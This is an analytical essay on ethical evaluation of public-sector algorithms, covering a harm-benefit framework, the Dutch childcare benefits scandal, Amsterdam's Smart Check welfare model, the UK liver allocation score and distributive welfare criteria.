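De Fine Licht and Folland offer public administrators a more explicit procedure. It is not a version of VSD and draws instead on moral philosophy, principles for trustworthy AI and theories of fair procedure. It has five steps:

1. Administrators identify the likely harms and benefits of a system and measure them, using the three questionnaires before and after it starts and comparing demographic groups.
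2. They weigh each harm and benefit by how severe it is, how avoidable it is, and whether it would have happened without the system.
3. They check the system's performance, explainability, fairness, legality and accountability. A system that fails any of the criteria cannot go ahead.
4. If values conflict, they eliminate the options that are clearly worse than others.
5. If a conflict between fundamental values remains, the people affected deliberate and then settle it by a method such as voting. Officials must publish their reasons and allow appeals.

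An example about public housing shows how the last two steps fit together. A city is choosing between its old first-come-first-served queue and three data-driven systems. It first rules out the queue, because another option does better on both accuracy and equal treatment of groups. It then rules out a highly accurate model, because the model uses people's social media data without their consent. That leaves two systems, an easily understood model with good accuracy and a points system that is less accurate but treats groups exactly equally. Neither is better on every value, and the framework supplies no final criterion, so the people affected have to deliberate.

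De Fine Licht and Folland's most distinctive claim, which concerns the second step, is that the moral reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size. They define a harm as an event that makes someone's wellbeing worse and a benefit as one that makes it better. To apply the claim, they multiply the scores for severity, avoidability and dependence on the system, each from 1 to 5, and divide the result by 1.5 if it is a benefit. With scores of 4, 4 and 5, a harm has a weight of 80 and an equal benefit a weight of about 53.

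De Fine Licht and Folland chose the figure of 1.5 by judgement, adjusting it until it gave consistent results in standard philosophical examples, and they advise agencies to refine it. The formula also has no term for how many people a system affects, so a harm to one family scores the same as an identical harm to thousands. De Fine Licht and Folland acknowledge that the framework does not fully settle how to distribute benefits and harms between people.

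The asymmetry between causing harm and withholding help has some appeal. A government that takes away someone's income by mistake harms her, and most people think this is worse than failing to improve the life of someone it has never dealt with. The asymmetry also stops officials from excusing serious errors by pointing to modest gains in efficiency. De Fine Licht and Folland cite a less convincing example in its support, the view that failing to rescue a drowning child is worse than failing to provide an equally large but less urgent benefit. Both are failures to help, so the example shows that urgency matters but not whether causing harm is worse than withholding help.

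A more practical difficulty is that officials must first decide which losses are harms. Suppose a city wrongly refuses a new applicant. She is worse off than she would have been if the city had followed its own rules, so by that comparison the refusal is a harm. But she is no worse off than before she applied, so by that comparison the city has only withheld a benefit, and her loss counts for a third less. De Fine Licht and Folland describe a comparative account of harm and a causal one that makes no such comparison, but do not choose between them. People who never apply fare worst under the discount, because anything the city might do for them is likely to count as a benefit.

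### The childcare benefits scandal

De Fine Licht and Folland illustrate their framework with a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the scheme. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. According to the Pulitzer Center, the accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the entire government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

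The benefits agency had used a model that learned from data which claims carried a high risk of fraud or error. According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, officials could select people for investigation because of a characteristic such as nationality. The model gave high scores disproportionately to people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. Staff who received a high-risk case did not know why the model had selected it, and some told investigators that they may have searched harder for problems to confirm the score. The agency stopped using the model in July 2020.

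De Fine Licht and Folland discuss this case together with a separate system, SyRI, which linked data from several agencies to detect welfare fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The two systems had similar faults, but SyRI was not the model behind the childcare scandal.

The first step of the worked example lists better fraud detection, deterrence and protection of public money as benefits, and invasion of privacy, stigma, financial ruin, distress and loss of trust in government as harms. In the second step, the harms receive hypothetical scores of 5 for severity, 4 for avoidability and 5 for dependence on the system, which multiply to 100 out of a possible 125. However, the published formula subtracts the last two scores from 6, even though the accompanying key already gives avoidable harms high numbers. Following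 both literally would give a score of 10. The systems fail the third step on fairness, transparency and accountability. The fourth step rejects the original designs on the grounds that targeted audits or human screening would have worked at least as well without discriminating. Affected families, advocacy groups, experts and policymakers would then deliberate on any redesign.

This is an easy case because every step supports the same conclusion, which would hold under almost any choice of weights. De Fine Licht and Folland acknowledge that the example does not validate the framework. The measurements would also have been difficult to make. Çapkurt reports that it is no longer possible to establish exactly how the model's scores affected individual citizens, because officials reused them for many purposes and other factors could trigger the same investigations.

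### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department knew about these failures when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. A caseworker in the city checks each welfare application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit her home unannounced. Meanwhile, the money she needs may be delayed. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said this could mean that the city had "wrongly harassed people".

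Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The Municipality of Amsterdam gave three aims for it in its register entry, *Researchworthiness*: to investigate fewer people needlessly, to stop residents from building up debts from payments they would have to repay, and to keep assistance affordable. It projected that the system would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. De Fine Licht and Folland's asymmetry would not help much to weigh those 125 people against applicants whom the city investigates by mistake. The city makes the mistaken payment and then demands it back, so both groups could say that the city had harmed them.

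The model used 15 inputs, including whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of her assets and how many addresses she had on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city would flag any application that scored above 0.56.

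The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. It did not estimate how much an investigation would hurt the applicant or how badly they needed the money.

Smart Check was a values-led project, though it was not labelled value-sensitive design. The register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and "The Ethical Guide". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the project's guiding approach as Responsible AI, a set of technical and ethical guidelines for fairness, transparency and accountability.

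### Testing and correcting for bias

Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and whether those results show bias depends on how one defines it.

| Measure | What it shows | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
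|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants flagged by mistake | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flags that are mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another.

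Amsterdam chose the false positive share for a reason to do with applicants' wellbeing, since it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. But the measure can be equal across groups even when the model wrongly flags 30 per cent of each one. It also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the applicant has savings or has three children and no food in the house.

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. Internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

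Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents with nothing to investigate were already more likely than other people to be flagged before the correction, and that the gap grew afterwards. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. VSD's search for indirect stakeholders might well have prompted someone to check.

### The council that advised against it

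In autumn 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented claimants' interests. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that members wanted to know whether the system would work to their advantage. After the council raised objections, the team cut the number of inputs and removed age. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

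The city went ahead. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to decide.

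The claimants therefore had a say in how Smart Check worked, but not in whether it should exist. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a page on the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, presents the project as an example of citizen participation. It credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council advised the city to stop. The guidelines also require officials to be clear from the start about what participants can influence. In December 2023, the city's executive proposed repealing the ordinance that governed the Participation Council, and the city council repealed it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal may have been unrelated to Smart Check.

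If Amsterdam had used VSD's value dams, the Participation Council's strong objection would have been enough to rule out Smart Check in 2022. But van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too, so the method might also have ruled out that process.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Çapkurt, Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408, or about 26 per cent. Staff went through a checklist before passing a flagged application to an investigator. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but none did. Çapkurt found it unclear whether the city told flagged applicants why the system had picked them.

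The number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer. A likely reason is that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since over half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but the change in bias was harder to explain. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

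Accounts differ on whether Smart Check chose its cases well. The city's evaluation, as Çapkurt reports it, found that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found hardly any difference in how often a flagged application deserved investigation. It also points out that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly.

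De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the system, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own decisions had been biased against women and Dutch nationals in the city's earlier tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Çapkurt similarly criticises the city's explanation that it could not rule out bias with certainty, arguing that nobody ever can and that the city therefore had to decide how much bias was acceptable. The model had failed to reduce investigations and the claimants' representatives had opposed it from the start, so stopping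 was still reasonable, but it did nothing for the people whom caseworkers wrongly investigate.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought Amsterdam had chosen the wrong problem. He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply. That system would also have to process personal data about poor residents, and some would object. But its typical mistake would be an unnecessary letter, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary investigation.

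## Maximising the sum of wellbeing: donor livers in the United Kingdom

Comparing an unnecessary letter to one resident with an unnecessary investigation of another means weighing one person's wellbeing against another's. Under the sum criterion, which comes from utilitarian philosophy, the best option is the one with the largest total wellbeing, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, where the terms are the wellbeing levels of everyone who has standing. How that total is distributed doesn't matter. The United Kingdom comes close to using this criterion for donated livers, offering many of them to the patients likely to gain the most extra life from them.

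### The argument for adding up

The argument runs as follows:

1. A public body should judge its options by their effects on people's wellbeing.
2. It is possible to measure wellbeing on one scale and compare it between people.
3. An equal gain matters equally, whoever receives it.
4. So the public body should choose the option with the largest total.

The case for judging by wellbeing is that public services exist for people. If a rule makes some people worse off and nobody better off, officials will struggle to explain its purpose. The main objection is that an option can be best for wellbeing and still be wrong. For example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. Utilitarians usually reply that people would then avoid hospitals, and more of them would die in the long run. A public body can more simply make consent a constraint and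 maximise wellbeing only among the options that respect it, but it then accepts that something other than wellbeing matters.

Parents, nurses and judges compare people's wellbeing every day. Some comparisons are easy, such as one person's broken leg with another's stubbed toe, but finer ones are harder. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Suppose one treatment raises a patient's life satisfaction from 4 to 6 out of 10, and another raises a different patient's from 4 to 7. To conclude from these scores that the second treatment does more good, we have to assume that a point represents the same amount of wellbeing for both patients. Health services avoid part of this problem by counting years of life, which are the same length for everyone. But a year of life is only a proxy for wellbeing,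 since a year of constant pain counts as much as a good one.

Treating equal gains equally is a form of impartiality. It stops officials from giving extra weight to their relatives, to likely voters or to people who are good at complaining. Critics object that a gain matters more if its recipient is badly off. If a drug could give an hour's relief either to someone who has been in pain for years or to someone who is usually well, many people would choose the long-term sufferer, even if the hour were worth the same to both. Utilitarians can favour a poor person when money does her more good, but not when the gains in wellbeing are equal.

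If equal gains in wellbeing matter equally, then for a fixed group of people only total wellbeing matters. Suppose two people have wellbeing of 10 and 2. Moving 4 units from the first to the second leaves them with 6 each, and since the loss and the gain are the same size, the result is neither better nor worse. Repeated transfers like this can turn any distribution into any other with the same total, so all of these distributions are equally good.

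This derivation assumes that one person's gain can cancel another person's loss. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism overlooks that people are separate. When someone has a painful operation to be healthier later, the benefit makes up for the pain because the same person gets both. If one patient dies because another got the liver, the recipient's gain doesn't make up for the loss to the patient who died.

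The economist John Harsanyi had already offered a good reply in the 1950s. Someone who had to choose a society's rules, with an equal chance of being any of its members, would want the highest average wellbeing, which in a fixed population means the highest total. Most people don't know whether they will ever need a liver, so they have a reason to want the rule that gets the most life from the available livers. The reply works less well for someone born with liver disease, who never had the same prospects as everyone else. Rawls's objection has limits too, because it cannot settle which of two dying patients should get a single liver when every rule leaves one of them uncompensated.

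### The National Liver Offering Scheme

Until March 2018, the UK offered donated livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose a patient according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, then introduced a national list ranked mainly by a statistical formula, the Transplant Benefit Score. Its designers did not use value-sensitive design. They fitted the formula to past patients' records, and new cases change it only when statisticians update it.

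NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more years of life gained from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list as expected results. These can conflict, because the patient closest to death is not always the one who will gain the most from a transplant. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS considered prioritising the sickest patients or those who would live longest after a transplant, but chose to prioritise those who would gain the most extra life.

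The choice followed a simulation, described by Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The designers built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using records from patients who were not included in building the models, they simulated who would have received livers under each model alone and under the two combined. The combined score did best, judged by deaths on the list and years of life.

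Not every liver is allocated by score. Children, people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs have separate routes to a faster transplant. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The national scheme covers livers from donors who have died of a brain injury. It randomly assigns about 10 per cent of those that reach its main adult list to patients with less common conditions, who are ranked by waiting time. Surgeons also turn down many offers. The UK carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. In about 2,400 cases, surgeons accepted the liver for a patient selected by score, not counting a few months early in the pandemic when the scheme was suspended.

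Patients must also qualify for the list before anyone scores them. Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*, give the thresholds that a national panel applies to exceptional cases. A patient needs a more than 50 per cent chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. They must also have either a more than 9 per cent risk of dying within a year without a transplant, or a very poor quality of life that a transplant should improve. The panel can add a patient to the list but cannot give them higher priority on it.

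### How the score works

A liver goes to one person, which makes the total easy to maximise. Write *b*ᵢ for how long patient *i* would live without this liver and *a*ᵢ for how long they would live with it. If patient *j* gets it, the total for everyone on the list is

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + (*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ).

The first part is the same whoever *j* is, so the total is largest when the liver goes to the patient with the biggest difference between *a* and *b*. The Transplant Benefit Score estimates this difference in four steps:

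1. When a liver becomes available, the software takes seven facts about the donor and 21 about each patient, such as age, type of disease and blood test results.
2. One model predicts how long each patient would survive without a transplant.
3. Another model predicts how long each would survive with this particular liver.
4. The software subtracts the first prediction from the second and sorts the patients by the result. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if the patient or the surgeons decline, it passes to the next.

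Both predictions stop at five years. For each day up to that point, the models estimate the chance that the patient will still be alive, and adding up those chances gives the expected number of days of life within the period. If *T*(*t*) is the chance of being alive on day *t* with a transplant and *W*(*t*) is the chance without one, then

score = [*T*(1) − *W*(1)] + [*T*(2) − *W*(2)] + … + [*T*(1826) − *W*(1826)].

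Suppose a liver suits two invented patients, Margaret, 62, and Daniel, 30. To keep the sum short, the table uses years instead of days and gives each patient's average chance of being alive during each year.

| Year | Margaret with transplant | Margaret without | Daniel with transplant | Daniel without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 45% | 95% | 85% |
| 2 | 90% | 15% | 92% | 62% |
| 3 | 88% | 6% | 89% | 43% |
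| 4 | 86% | 3% | 87% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 1% | 85% | 20% |
| Expected years of life | 4.40 | 0.70 | 4.48 | 2.40 |

Margaret gains 3.70 years, or about 1,350 days, and Daniel gains 2.08 years, or about 760 days, so Margaret gets the offer. The two would do almost equally well after a transplant, but Daniel would survive longer without one.

### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

UK policy judges a scheme for allocating livers by how long patients survive from the day they join the waiting list, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. This is the right starting point for summing wellbeing, because counting from the day of the transplant would leave out everyone who died waiting.

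Allen and colleagues compared national records from before the scheme with those from its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. Chance would not easily explain the first two differences. But the UK had begun sharing livers nationally at the same time as it adopted the score, and sharing alone could have saved lives by sending livers to regions with sicker patients.

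NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, contains a longer series. The table shows what happened to adults on the non-emergency list, grouped by the year they joined. Its last two columns count people who died or were removed because their condition had worsened.

| Joined the list | Transplant within 1 year | Still on the list after 1 year | Died or too ill within 1 year | Died or too ill within 2 years |
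|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 65% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015–16 | 67% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016–17 | 71% | 14% | 11% | not given |
| *Scheme begins* | | | | |
| 2018–19 | 74% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019–20 | 70% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020–21 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021–22 | 59% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022–23 | 60% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023–24 | 61% | 26% | 8% | not complete |

The improvement was large at first but has since shrunk. Among people who joined the waiting list in 2022–23, 12 per cent had died or become too ill for a transplant within two years, which is no better than in 2015–16. The scheme may have postponed some deaths without preventing them. But a smaller share of patients now get a transplant within a year, which would tend to raise the number of deaths under any ranking. The pandemic also disrupted transplants in 2020 and 2021. The figures are consistent with the scheme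 still saving lives, but they can't show how many.

### Why older patients score higher

Younger adults have waited longer since the scheme began. Before then, people aged 26 to 39 could expect to wait 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The median age of people joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, but the mix of ages among those who received livers changed significantly.

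In 2024, researchers estimated scores for 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. They used the patients' real ages and blood results and representative synthetic data. The table gives the median for each age group, with disease severity on the UK's standard scale. A patient normally needs at least 49 on that scale to join the list.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
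|---|---|---|
| Disease severity | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group's score was almost twice the younger group's, although both were equally ill by the standard measure. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to join the list, while many younger patients would have had to be severely ill to score as high.

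The five-year limit makes this gap almost impossible to close, because years of life beyond it don't count. Five years is 1,826 days, so a patient whose predicted survival without a transplant is 861 days can gain at most 965 days, even if the operation were certain to succeed.

To see the effect of changing the limit, suppose that with a transplant Margaret would live on average another 12 years and Daniel another 25.

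| Period counted | Margaret's gain | Daniel's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 years | 7.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Whole lifetime | 11.3 years | 22.2 years |

If the sum counted benefit over a whole lifetime, Daniel would get the liver. The preference for older patients therefore comes from the prediction that they will die sooner without a transplant, combined with a time limit that leaves out the main advantage of treating the young. Summing alone doesn't produce it. A sum with no limit would often favour younger patients, and older ones could then complain that the NHS was writing them off. Extending the limit modestly might change little, since Margaret is still ahead at ten years. These figures are invented, however, and the point at which a younger patient overtakes an older one would depend on the actual patients.

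Even if whole lifetimes count, the prospect of more donor livers is a reason to put Margaret first. The score covers only one liver at a time. Daniel will probably still be alive in a year and Margaret probably won't, so giving her this liver and him a later one could save both, which would produce a larger total than saving Daniel alone. This works only if a suitable liver reaches him before he becomes too ill, which the score does not take into account. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, making a successful transplant less likely, and that some die.

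The accuracy of the predictions is also uncertain. Older people may die sooner than younger people with the same blood results, in which case the old system was failing them. Death rates on the list became more equal across age groups after 2018, which is some evidence for this. But the model was trained on records of past waiting lists. Doctors had chosen who joined those lists, and patients often received a transplant before anyone could see how long they would have lived without one. Biases in those records could exaggerate the effect of age.

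### The defence and the critics

The scheme's designers defend it by citing its results. Allen and colleagues conclude that it met its objectives and say its managers continue to look for groups it may disadvantage. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list and treat those most in need. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. That is true while livers are scarce, but it is equally true of the 2018 change.

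McGowan defends the scheme by appealing to need, although its stated aim is benefit. In practice the two may be close. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most have an expected survival of around 4.5 years within the five-year limit. Predicted survival after a transplant therefore differs little between patients, and the score mostly measures how soon they will die without a new liver. If so, the fall in deaths is evidence for ranking by urgency or sharing livers nationally, but offers little evidence on whether a public body should maximise total benefit.

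Narayanan and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of good records beyond five years after a transplant. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger patients. A VSD team would hope to learn about this sort of problem from the people affected, but the NHS kept the limit even after hearing about it.

Some clinicians argue that younger patients deserve more help because they were often born with liver disease, while older patients are more likely to have damaged their livers by drinking. The sum criterion gives this argument no weight because it ignores how people came to need help. In practice, favouring the young for this reason would also use age as a rather unfair proxy for responsibility, since many older patients are not to blame for their illness.

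Narayanan and colleagues think the public should decide democratically whether to use a utilitarian rule, which they do not themselves oppose. They worry that officials adopt one without deliberating because life-years are easier to calculate than what patients deserve. This criticism is only partly fair to the liver scheme, whose designers compared need, survival after a transplant and benefit before choosing, and reserved some livers for patients who would score badly. It applies better to the five-year limit, because a gap in the data determined how much of a young person's future counted, which is a moral question.

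The score does not include quality of life. Seven patient organisations asked for it to be added in the *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response led by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. One patient had become too ill to work by the second year of a three-year wait, and another, who was 27 at transplant, had made a plan to end their life. Two patients who each gain 700 days get the same score, even if one can work while waiting and the other can barely get off the sofa. Adding quality of life would bring the total closer to wellbeing, but it could create a new unfairness, because a scale that rates life with a disability as worse would make a year gained by a disabled patient count for less.

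### A model that treated cancer as an advantage

The most serious technical error concerned liver cancer. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, created simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer to their records. Adding cancer lowered their chance of being offered a liver, because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. For a patient with one small tumour, predicted survival roughly doubled.

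The likely cause is that the designers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sets of records. Each model could look sensible on its own, and the absurdity appeared only when researchers changed one fact about a patient. In the scheme's first three years, the score rarely directed livers to patients with cancer, who were 58 per cent more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

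Patients and doctors had little chance of catching such mistakes. Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and needed a liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis, found out by accident that a score would decide her place. As Narayanan and colleagues recount from a *Financial Times* investigation, NHS staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand the score. Her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal against it. She eventually learned how age affected the score by using an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a critic of the scheme, and his team.

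### Corrections and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, partly to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the effect of age. The NHS could collect better data, require the ages of recipients to match an agreed distribution, or remove age from the formula. They like the last option least, though they think it would be the easiest to defend to the public. If older patients die sooner than their blood results suggest, a model without age would underestimate their need.

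A formal review of the scheme produced draft recommendations in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to that draft, the reviewers proposed replacing the benefit score with one based on need, which would include quality of life as well as the risk of death. They also recommended that age should not enter the formula unadjusted, that patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and that everyone should have access to a score calculator. The charity welcomed most of this but wanted local doctors to keep control of the livers outside the national scheme until the new system had proved fair. It noted that the NHS had still not made some changes to the current scheme that it had agreed to more than five years earlier.

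The review is complete, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, says Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will put it into practice. Rowe is one of the researchers who exposed the cancer error. Moving from benefit to need may change the ranking less than it seems, because the five-year limit already makes the score behave much like a measure of need. The treatment of age and quality of life could have a larger effect on who gets a liver.

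## Criteria that look at how wellbeing is distributed

The reviewers who wanted to rank liver patients by need were moving away from the sum criterion, which ignores how badly off each patient already is. The sum criterion is a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by the wellbeing levels of all the people counted. Distributive criteria are also social welfare functions, but their rankings depend on how wellbeing is distributed as well as on the total. There are several distributive criteria, and they often rank the same outcomes differently.

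### Three residents and one budget

Suppose a council measures wellbeing from 0 to 10 and can spend the same budget on three residents in three ways.

| | Ruth | Omar | Joan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Option X | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Option Y | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| Option Z | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |

Ruth is expensive to help, perhaps because she has several illnesses at once. The more the council spends on her, the less wellbeing it gets for its money.

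The priority criterion applies a function *g* to each person's wellbeing and adds the results, so the score is *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ). The function always rises, but more slowly at higher levels of wellbeing. If *g* is the square root, for example, a rise in wellbeing from 2 to 3 adds 0.32 to the score, while a rise from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's wellbeing together.

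Maximin means making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Leximin adds a way to break ties by comparing the next worst off, and then the next, until the options differ. Sufficiency means bringing as many people as possible up to a threshold. For equality, *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives the formula of average wellbeing minus λ times the variance, which measures how spread out the levels are. A larger λ gives equality more weight.

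| Criterion | Quantity to make as large as possible | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ | 20 | 19 | 18 | X |
| Priority, with square roots | √*w*₁ + √*w*₂ + √*w*₃ | 7.41 | 7.45 | 7.30 | Y |
| Nash product | *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *w*₃ | 162 | 216 | 200 | Y |
| Priority, with −1/*w* | −1/*w*₁ − 1/*w*₂ − 1/*w*₃ | −0.722 | −0.528 | −0.525 | Z |
| Maximin | the lowest *w* | 2 | 4 | 5 | Z |
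| Sufficiency, threshold 5 | number of people at 5 or above | 2 | 2 | 3 | Z |
| Equality, λ = 0.1 | average − 0.1 × variance | 5.58 | 5.91 | 5.80 | Y |

If the council chooses X, it has to tell Ruth that she gets nothing because the money does more for Omar. If it chooses Y, Ruth gains two points but Omar loses three, getting one instead of four. Z gives Ruth one more point than Y does, but Omar and Joan each get one point less, which leaves them with no help.

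### From the sum to maximin in one formula

Several of these criteria belong to a single family. The economist Anthony Atkinson introduced functions of this kind in 1970, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on when AI tools should ask their users for more information, uses a version of the formula:

*W* = (*w*₁¹⁻ᵞ + *w*₂¹⁻ᵞ + … + *w*ₙ¹⁻ᵞ) / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 the formula is the sum. At γ = 1 it would divide by zero, so economists replace each term with the logarithm of *w*. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original numbers, as *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) notes, so γ = 1 ranks options as the Nash product does. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

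For small gains, each person's welfare weight is proportional to 1/*w*ᵞ, so the council can calculate how much more a small gain for Ruth counts than the same gain for Joan.

| γ | Criterion | Weight on Ruth (at 2) compared with Joan (at 8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum | 1 | X |
| 0.5 | Square roots | 2 | Y |
| 1 | Nash product | 4 | Y |
| 2 | −1/*w* | 16 | Z |
| No limit | Maximin | No limit | Z |

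The choice changes from X to Y at a γ of about 0.43, and from Y to Z at about 1.83. Two councillors who both believe in helping the worse off could therefore vote for different options.

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that shows how strong the priority given to the worse off sometimes has to be. Parents can move to a city, where their disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where their healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. Nagel thought that choosing the city would be the egalitarian decision, but the square-root and product rules both favour the suburb, as the sum does. The first function in the table to favour the city is −1/*w*, and it does so only narrowly.

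### Money, wellbeing and error rates

Officials who say that a system should favour the disadvantaged may mean one of several things. One is that money does less good to people who already have plenty. The sum criterion already allows for this, since it would give £500 to Ruth rather than Joan if the money would help Ruth more.

Under the priority criterion, Ruth's gain would matter more even if £500 raised both women's wellbeing by exactly one point, because she is worse off. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, take from Parfit this distinction between the diminishing usefulness of resources and the diminishing moral importance of wellbeing. The two are easy to confuse in practice. An analyst who adds up the square roots of everyone's incomes may be estimating how much wellbeing the income produces, or she may be giving priority to the poor. She has to decide which,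 because a council that wants to do both needs two adjustments, and one that wants only to estimate wellbeing could easily adjust for it twice.

In machine learning, "fairness" often means that a system makes mistakes equally often in different groups, which is roughly what Amsterdam wanted from its welfare model. Equal error rates do not measure wellbeing, because they count every mistake the same regardless of how much harm it does. A city could also equalise the rates by making more mistakes about the group it had treated better, which would harm some people without helping anyone.

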